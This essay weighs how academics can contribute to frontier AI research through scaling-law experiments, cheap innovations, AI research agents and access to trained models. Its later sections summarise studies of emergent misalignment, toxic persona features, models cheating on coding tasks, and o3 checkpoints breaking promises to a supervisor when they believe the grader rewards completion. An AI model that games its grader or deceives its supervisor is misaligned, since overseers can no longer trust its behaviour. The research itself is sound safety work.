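CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because no country in the region could afford the largest accelerators alone. Many people have proposed a similar shared laboratory for AI. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open training data, called in 2023 for an international facility with about 100,000 chips. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed an institution that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The European Commission has begun with a much smaller "virtual" institute called RAISE, which connects existing researchers and machines.

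The argument for the full version is that no other option would let publicly funded researchers build leading models. With 100,000 H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month and have the rest of the year for experiments. They could study a frontier model from the start of training and publish what they found. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AI institution with the same two rules would almost perfectly suit a researcher who had turned down a classified project. Nationality need not be a barrier, since thousands of US-based scientists use CERN although the United States is not a member.

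Its critics can point out that CERN has no commercial rival. A physicist who wants to use the world's most powerful collider has to go to Geneva, while a leading AI researcher can choose a company with more chips and much higher pay. An AI machine would also have to be built much faster than a collider. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it first ran in 2008, and it still leads its field. An AI machine that took even five years to arrive would be obsolete on opening unless its designers kept updating the hardware order. Some critics also object to the aim itself, because a public laboratory that published frontier models would make dangerous capabilities available to everyone and give the companies another competitor to race against.

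Funding is a bigger obstacle here than governance. CERN runs on roughly $1.5 billion a year, and Anthropic spent more than six times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even the Brussels proposal would give a new institution only €10 billion to €12 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Governments would have to renew that sum every year and raise it steeply to stay at the frontier, and the UK's experience suggests that they find it easier to make a one-time purchase of a machine.

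A laboratory that aimed for a tenth of frontier scale would be much easier to sustain. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it could train a model somewhat larger than Apertus several times, vary the data or method each time, and publish every result, which no frontier lab does. It would not build leading models, so the proposal would lose most of its political appeal. But researchers who want to understand how such models come to behave as they do would still be better off there than at any current university cluster.

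## Choosing problems where small experiments predict large ones

A university group that cannot build a leading model might still invent a method that frontier labs adopt. These labs test ideas on small models and use the results to estimate how they would work on large ones, and a university group can do the same. The estimates are more reliable for some ideas than for others, because some improvements are equally large at every scale while others grow, shrink or reverse as compute increases.

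### How labs predict a large run from small ones

During pretraining, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. In many experiments, loss has fallen along a simple curve as compute increased:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute in FLOP. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The number *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets how quickly the loss falls towards the floor. Researchers call this kind of curve a scaling law.

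*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that before a large run, a lab wants to know what performance to expect, how best to divide compute between model size and data, and which training settings work best. To find out, researchers choose several small compute budgets. For each one, they train models of different sizes, giving the smaller models more data so that every run uses the same amount of compute, and record the best result. They then fit a curve through the best results and extend it to the large budget. To test a new method, they repeat the process with the method added and compare the two curves.

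Much of the work is tuning, because a bad learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) can make a good method look bad. In their own experiments on game-playing agents, Zheng and colleagues tried every combination of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes (how much data goes into each correction) and four model sizes, 196 in all, at each of seven budgets.

Even people with plenty of compute can get the extrapolation wrong. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins, concluded from small runs that model size should grow faster than the amount of data as compute increased. OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Two years later a DeepMind team found that the two should grow at the same pace, and trained its Chinchilla model on about 20 tokens per parameter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*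 (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier error partly to the small size of the test models. At those sizes the two recipes perform almost equally well, and the wrong one does noticeably worse only in larger runs.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose a professor compares an established method, A, with a new one, B. The numbers here are invented, but the curves have the usual form:

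A: loss above the floor = 1.00 × (C / 10¹⁸)^(−0.05)

B: loss above the floor = 1.20 × (C / 10¹⁸)^(−0.07)

B starts out worse and improves faster.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor, A | Loss above the floor, B | Compute A would need to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.03 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.16 times |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 0.63 | the same |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 7 times |
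| 10²⁶ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 41 times |

A run of 10²⁰ FLOP takes about 70 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. At that size, A would match B with a sixth of the compute, so a group that made only this comparison would drop B. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a lab would need 41 times as much compute to match B using A. At October's rental price, the run would cost $192 million with B and nearly $8 billion with A.

The professor could have noticed this by training both methods at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. B's loss is 20 percent higher than A's in the smallest runs, 15 percent higher in the middle ones and 9 percent higher in the largest, so the curves are converging. These six runs would cost about $430. Trying 196 combinations of settings for each run would cost about $84,000, a seventh of the cost of the compute that one Kempner lab can use in 90 days.

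The prediction is sensitive to small errors in B's exponent, though. If the true exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.07, the curves would cross near 10²⁶ FLOP and B would be worth almost nothing to a lab. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two exponents give losses only 0.04 apart, and a slightly worse learning rate could easily hide that difference.

Some questions need no extrapolation. If a new program performs exactly the same calculation in less time, it produces the same model as the old one at every size, so researchers only have to check its output and measure its speed. Other questions can't be answered with small runs, such as whether a method for coordinating thousands of chips works. Improvements can also interfere with each other. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several that had each helped separately, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured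 reduction was only 7.9-fold. A method that helps a plain university model may therefore do little for a lab's model that already includes a dozen other improvements.

Loss is also not the same as ability, and a professor who lowers it has improved only one stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can then change the model a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

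### Methods that began on a few chips

The best evidence that modest compute can be enough is Barnett's (2025) *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that developers used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the training runs reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the peak speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

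About half of the innovations fit under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half needed hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI by restricting compute and concluded that even strict caps would not dramatically slow the search for better algorithms. The same results suggest that university researchers can contribute to that search with limited compute.

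A Kempner lab's 3×10²³ FLOP is more than the total reported for any of the 36 innovations except a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once. But three of the other 35 needed more chips than the lab's 96. An academic with four A100s for four months would have about 5×10²¹ FLOP, enough for 23 of the innovations. The original experiments for nine of those used far more chips, however, usually because the method was about coordinating them. That leaves 14 within reach of a typical academic.

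These totals leave out failed experiments and the larger runs that a company does later to check that a method still works. If the true totals were ten times the reported ones, 25 of the innovations would still fit the Kempner lab's budget.

Yet Barnett classifies only seven of the 36 as academic. Six of the seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost under $2,000 to rent today, so a shortage of compute cannot fully explain why academics produced so few. Companies also have more people working on these problems and a better idea of what their models need. They cite their own work more readily, too. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

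This work may be getting harder to do at a university. The FLOP reported for innovations that took a significant amount of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, three times what the Kempner lab can use in 90 days. Some of this growth probably happened because researchers use whatever chips they have, in which case the compute required is rising more slowly than the compute reported.

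#### FlashAttention

In a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, each token draws on information from other tokens through a step called attention. The usual program for this step wrote a huge table of comparisons between tokens to the GPU's main memory, then read it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory, keeping running totals instead of storing the whole table. The result is mathematically the same, and this equivalence also holds for larger models.

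Barnett estimates that the experiments took 6.2×10²⁰ FLOP on hardware equivalent to about eight A100s. Renting that much compute today would cost about $1,200. Meta used the method in its Llama models.

The team had strong ties to industry. Christopher Ré, one of the senior researchers, had already co-founded the AI chip company SambaNova, and soon after this work he co-founded Together AI, a cloud company where Dao became chief scientist. When Dao and others rewrote the method for the H100 in 2024, the co-authors included employees of Nvidia and Meta. University researchers could invent the method using a few chips, but keeping it fast on each new generation took people with inside knowledge of the hardware.

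#### Direct preference optimization

Developers often improve a model with human judgements about which of two answers is better. The standard procedure was to train a second model to predict these judgements and then use it to score answers during reinforcement learning. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that a developer could skip both steps. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on the pairs themselves by minimizing:

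loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises more, relative to its starting value, than the rejected answer's does.

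The DPO experiments needed little compute because they started from models that others had pretrained. One pass over 170,000 pairs of answers, at perhaps 600 tokens a pair, comes to about 10⁸ tokens. Training a model with 2.8 billion parameters, one of the sizes used, on that many tokens takes about 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or little more than an hour on one H100. The largest model in the experiments had about six billion parameters. Meta later used DPO on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion, so the method still worked on a model nearly 70 times larger.

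The DPO team was also well connected. Chelsea Finn, a senior member, had worked at Google, and Eric Mitchell, a lead author, later joined OpenAI.

#### Muon

Some cheap inventions come from outside universities. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. At that speed, one attempt costs about 50 cents. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections to its parameters). The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Keller Jordan, Muon's main inventor, joined OpenAI.

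The contest model has 124 million parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, had to add a safeguard because training with Muon became unstable in its larger models. The contest could not have revealed that problem, but it gave Moonshot, which had far more chips, enough reason to look for it.

These cases are all successes, so they are a poor guide to how likely such work is to succeed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that leading contributors to the speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed, even though feedback there takes only minutes.

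### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out where that factor came from. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, they could account for less than a factor of 100.

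They argue that most of the rest exists only at larger scale. They trained Transformers alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and found that the Transformer's curve was steeper. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Their curves and estimates imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times when extended to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large training run of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

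If that is right, a decade of research has made training thousands of times more efficient for companies with large machines, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for someone training very small models, who has gained more from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that an important idea, like method B, may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so people without much compute may fail to recognize the ideas that matter most.

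The history of the two big changes partly supports this. Testing Chinchilla's recipe took about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, more than most academics could get. But the original Transformer experiments took only 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, which would cost about $77 today. The Transformer already beat its rivals at that size, and its advantage grew with scale. So an idea that depends on scale for most of its value can still show promise on a small machine.

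The largest Transformer in the MIT experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figure of 3,360 comes from extending the curves over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a modest error in the LSTM's slope would change that figure, and that better settings for LSTMs might shrink the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found negligible changes in slope, but it relied on a statistical fit to published results. The MIT experiments are better evidence because they compare designs directly, though they cover few of them. They also suggest that a university can detect a difference in slope without frontier compute if it trains models at several sizes and tunes all of them properly.

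*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods suited to it. Researchers who looked for ways to improve small models might find many. Those improvements would help people who run small models but would do little for someone who wants to influence the largest ones.

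### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, where methods for predicting large runs are newer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. That is roughly a million H100-hours, as much as Voltage Park gave to the whole NAIRR pilot. Several of the researchers came from universities and did the work at Meta.

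One study trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and plotted the share it solved against compute. The curve was S-shaped and levelled off at a ceiling that differed between methods. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones, so comparing methods only at small budgets can mislead. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Several popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mainly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling.

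For stable methods, the early part of a run predicted the rest. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the result at 100,000. They were extrapolating by a factor of two, whereas an academic would need to extrapolate by a factor of a hundred or more. To get a reliable fit, they also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which would cost an academic about $10,000. A single 16,000-hour run, the length they used for their main comparisons, would cost about $110,000.

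Those predictions were for longer training runs of the same model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) examined whether results carry over between models of different sizes, also in mathematics. A power law predicted how efficiently larger models would learn, and the benefit of extra size gradually levelled off. The pattern held in a second family of models. This is encouraging for academics, but a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which isn't true of much of what labs now teach their models.

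Zheng and colleagues extrapolated their results a hundredfold in two computer games. Their largest run set a record on one of the games and used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day even at 10 percent utilization. Average scores did not extrapolate well, but a rating based on which agent did better in head-to-head comparisons did. In one game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they argue that some reinforcement-learning tasks may have no scaling law at all. A professor can afford to study questions like these, but showing that an answer applies to a large language model is expensive.

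### Anthropic's disclosure about compute

In the December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. A commenter points out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The disclosure does not look self-serving, although an AI company has some reason to credit its own cleverness over its chips. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news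 report, says that Anthropic wants regulators to lower their threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

The disclosure is encouraging for an outsider with good ideas. If algorithms drive progress, someone who improves them is working on the most important part of the problem. University researchers also have less far to extrapolate when final runs are smaller. An experiment of 10²² FLOP is a thousandth the size of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but a ten-thousandth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

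But the best algorithms are secret, so an outsider does not know what to improve on. Gundlach and colleagues show that the wrong baseline can be misleading. Transformers that switch on only part of the network for each token appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. A professor who beats the best public recipe by 30 percent may have rediscovered something a lab did two years ago.

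Labs are unlikely to help. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A researcher who has just left a lab knows the true baseline unusually well, but that knowledge goes out of date.

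Kaplan's two claims also conflict less than they seem to. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, and a final run that needs less compute leaves them more chips for experiments. A smaller training run therefore doesn't mean that the compute gap has stopped mattering.

### Do AI research agents narrow the gap?

AI agents can now propose a change to a training program, write the code, run it and try again. They are most obviously useful to researchers who have no engineers. A professor with two students can have agents write fast GPU code or search for good memory settings, work that a frontier lab would give to specialists.

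AI research agents also use a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They did about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 H200-hours on idle chips, worth about $64,000 at September's price. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The same work would take nearly five months on an academic's four GPUs, if they were H200s.

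Newer models are better at this. METR found in April 2026 that agents had contributed to four speedrun records, none of which involved a deep idea. In a later test by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between a starting program and the human record in under nine days. Some of that improvement may come from human solutions in its training data, but ideas and code are clearly getting easier to produce, which leaves the experiments as the main cost.

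METR (2026) guessed in July that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would only double the pace of research and development overall, because compute would not grow with them. The simplest formula that fits this guess is:

research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If agents multiply everyone's labour by the same amount, both labs and universities produce more, but the ratio of their outputs stays the same. If agents do engineering work that a small university group lacks the staff for, the group's labour grows by a larger factor than the lab's, and the group partly catches up. With equal labour but a tenth of the compute, the group would still produce only about 36 percent as much as the lab.

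The formula assumes that extra labour always helps a little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms have no effect until developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, agents would soon give a university more good ideas than it had the compute to use, while a lab could act on them.

So far the labs seem to be speeding up. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). For researchers outside the labs, agents probably narrow the gap on problems where checking an idea takes little compute, such as faster code or a mathematical argument, and widen it on problems where every idea needs its own training run.

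### Sorting problems by the scale that settles them

Before choosing a problem, a researcher can ask how small an experiment could be and still persuade a lab to try the idea. The answer depends on why a result from a small model might not hold in a large one.

| Type of claim | Experiment that would settle it | Compute for the experiment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same calculation takes less time or memory | Check that outputs match, then measure speed | A few GPUs for days | FlashAttention |
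| A new way to adjust a finished model works better | Apply it to open-weight models of several sizes | One to eight GPUs for hours or weeks | DPO |
| A pretraining change saves compute at every scale | Train at several budgets, predict a larger run, then do that run | 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Muon |
| A reinforcement-learning method has a higher ceiling | Continue each run well past the misleading early stage | Thousands of GPU-hours per method | Khatri and colleagues' comparisons |
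| Training works on thousands of chips, or stays stable in the largest models | Run it at that size | A frontier lab's | Muon's instability in large models |

A researcher testing a pretraining change should write down the predicted result of the largest run before starting it. A curve that correctly predicts a run ten times larger is much more convincing than one that only fits the points it came from, which proves little. If the new method performs worse at every size tested but the gap is shrinking, the researcher should also calculate how far the point where the two curves cross would move if the slope were slightly wrong.

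Zheng and colleagues' results support at most about a hundredfold extrapolation, and they come from games. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in one such step, the largest test run would have to be 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $1.9 million, or half of the largest UK award, which is more than nearly every professor can afford. But professors don't have to run every test themselves, because labs run their own intermediate tests. Moonshot used Muon in Kimi K2 because a contest on eight GPUs gave it a good reason to pay for the next test. If even the first convincing experiment needs thousands of chips, the problem is better left to people who have them.

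## Working on models that companies have already trained

Some of the most useful experiments on finished models cost a few dollars each, because the developer has already paid for the pretraining. In this third kind of frontier-relevant work, access is usually scarcer than compute, because the company decides how much of its model outsiders can see, what they can change and how long the model stays available.

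### Five levels of access

Most people can only send a model text and read what comes back, through a chat window or an API (a connection that lets a program send thousands of requests). Evaluators call this black-box access. It is enough to measure error rates, compare models or look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but it is a poor way to find out what a model cannot do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards on a released product can hide the model's real abilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too little data.

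Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them, which the customer can then query. Researchers never see the parameters, but they can test how training on one subject changes behaviour on another.

With open weights, researchers can do almost anything to a finished model. They can read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), alter them mid-calculation, or train the safeguards away. To learn how the model came to behave as it does, they also need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies access to training data, source code and versions without safety training separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because someone can have all of a model's weights and none of these.

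At the last level are models that a company uses internally and has not released.

| Access | Studies it permits | Who has it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Error rates, comparisons, jailbreaks, behaviour of agents | Anyone who pays, and some academics free |
| Fine-tuning through an API | How new training changes a closed model's behaviour | At OpenAI, existing customers only, until January |
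| Open weights | Reading and changing a model's internals, any further training | Anyone with the hardware |
| Checkpoints and training data | When a trait appeared, and what produced it | Anyone, for a few open models such as Olmo 3; for leading models, staff and invited partners |
| Internal models | Tests of the strongest models before release | Staff and invited partners |

### Emergent misalignment

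In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them from outside the frontier labs, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other topics, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave practically none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone could not be the cause.

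The experiment was cheap. If each example had 500 tokens, which is probably too many, the whole set came to 3 million. OpenAI then charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o, so one run cost at most about $75. The same training on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters takes:

6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 3×10⁶ ≈ 6×10¹⁷ FLOP

That is less than half an hour on one H100 at 40 percent utilization, or a little over a dollar at October's rental price. Even at 10 percent utilization, a hundred runs would cost less than $500. Betley's team also paid for many control runs and for grading the answers, but an ordinary professor could have afforded the whole project.

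OpenAI responded within four months with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the effect and tested how widely it occurs. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

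They next looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one and found ten that controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Only 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

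Anthropic's researchers also took up the subject, reporting in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in settings unrelated to code. An idea that cost outsiders perhaps $75 a run had given two frontier labs a new research programme. It is less clear whether it changed how they train the models they release. Wang and colleagues propose using the toxic feature as an early warning, because it sometimes became more active before any test of behaviour showed a problem, but their proposal doesn't show that the labs use it this way.

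Outsiders could not have done OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-4o because they had no access to its activations, but they could do it on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the same method at the University of Bonn on four open-weight models. Bad training again strengthened features linked to jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By adjusting single features, they could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62 percent of its answers, or bring a misaligned one back almost to normal. They then matched the features to a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Proving that such stories create the features would require pretraining a model without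 the stories, which is close to what Geodesic did on Isambard-AI.

### An experiment that needed OpenAI's checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which Betley's team could not have studied from outside. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to seek a high score from the grader, the program that evaluates its answers. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

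To tell them apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the independent testing group Apollo Research, planted false beliefs in two copies of a model by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have worked, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

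The models were checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow the grader's preference also rose during training. The run included no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than usual in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty, but comparing the two copies largely controls for this.

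A professor could get enough compute to use this method. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 20 million tokens. They also tested the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses about 5 billion parameters for each token. Fine-tuning one copy of that model takes about 6×10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as the emergent misalignment run. The obstacle is that no professor has a series of checkpoints from a frontier lab's reinforcement-learning run. Olmo 3's published checkpoints are the nearest substitute, but its reinforcement learning was far smaller, and the trait may not appear at that scale.

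Apollo is an outside organization, so a university group could in principle do such work in the same way. The group would need the company's agreement, and the company could end the partnership or object to publication in a way that it cannot when researchers use downloaded weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

As of May, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an estimated average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. That gap was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Newer estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

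*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions that anyone can read, so the figure from private tests is probably closer to the truth. The median foundation-model project lasts about four months, so even on the lowest estimate of four months, the best open model at the start of a project will be about eight months behind by the end.

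That is still close enough for most purposes. GPT-4o was nine months old when Betley's team published. Running the largest open models is a bigger problem. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision, so just loading it takes 11 H100s, and a typical academic has four GPUs.

### Services that lend the hardware

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University and funded by NSF, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines so that researchers do not have to. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change. The NNsight software turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to a server where the model is already running. The server runs these operations between the model's own steps and returns only the results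 the researcher asked to save. In one example, raising the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model makes it complete "The truth is the" with the word "lie".

Because many people share one copy of the model, nobody has to reserve 11 GPUs for an experiment that lasts a second. The service is free to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It suits a former lab employee who has just arrived at a university and has no machines yet. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features old models, Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024 and gpt-oss-20B from August 2025, but users can ask NDIF to load others, including checkpoints. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* notes that NDIF draws on NAIRR resources, so the same lack of money for new chips could also affect it.

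NDIF does not replace a fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells access to one called Tinker. Customers decide how to train an open-weight model, and the company supplies the GPUs. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research and lists emergent misalignment as an example topic. In cash, $50,000 would rent about 18,000 H100-hours at October's transaction price, 14 times an equal share of Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR.

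Tinker customers can also fine-tune Inkling, the open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July. The company used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A researcher who finds an odd trait in Inkling therefore has to consider whether it came from Kimi.

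### What the labs offer outsiders

OpenAI's largest programme for academics gives them access to ChatGPT. The programme opened in July 2026, and its first wave drew more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI filled the 10,000 places by lottery. In November the company raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators free access to ChatGPT Plus. This will help a biologist who wants to use a model, but it gives someone who wants to study the model only the lowest level of access, which is cheap anyway.

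OpenAI began a different experiment on October 26, when it published three discoveries by its models in mathematics, computing and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to make sense of the results. These experts study the proofs, but only people who can examine a model can study how it found them.

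Companies give a few organizations early access for safety testing, but often only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from queries alone to full use of a model's internals, and argue that companies could provide the highest level without handing over the weights. NDIF already works this way for open models. Researchers send their code to the model and receive only the results.

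A company would still have reason to hesitate, because outsiders can deduce details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities alone, and activations would reveal more. The company would have to restrict what researchers saved, which would rule out some studies. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes current access to closed models' internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

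### Losing a model in the middle of a study

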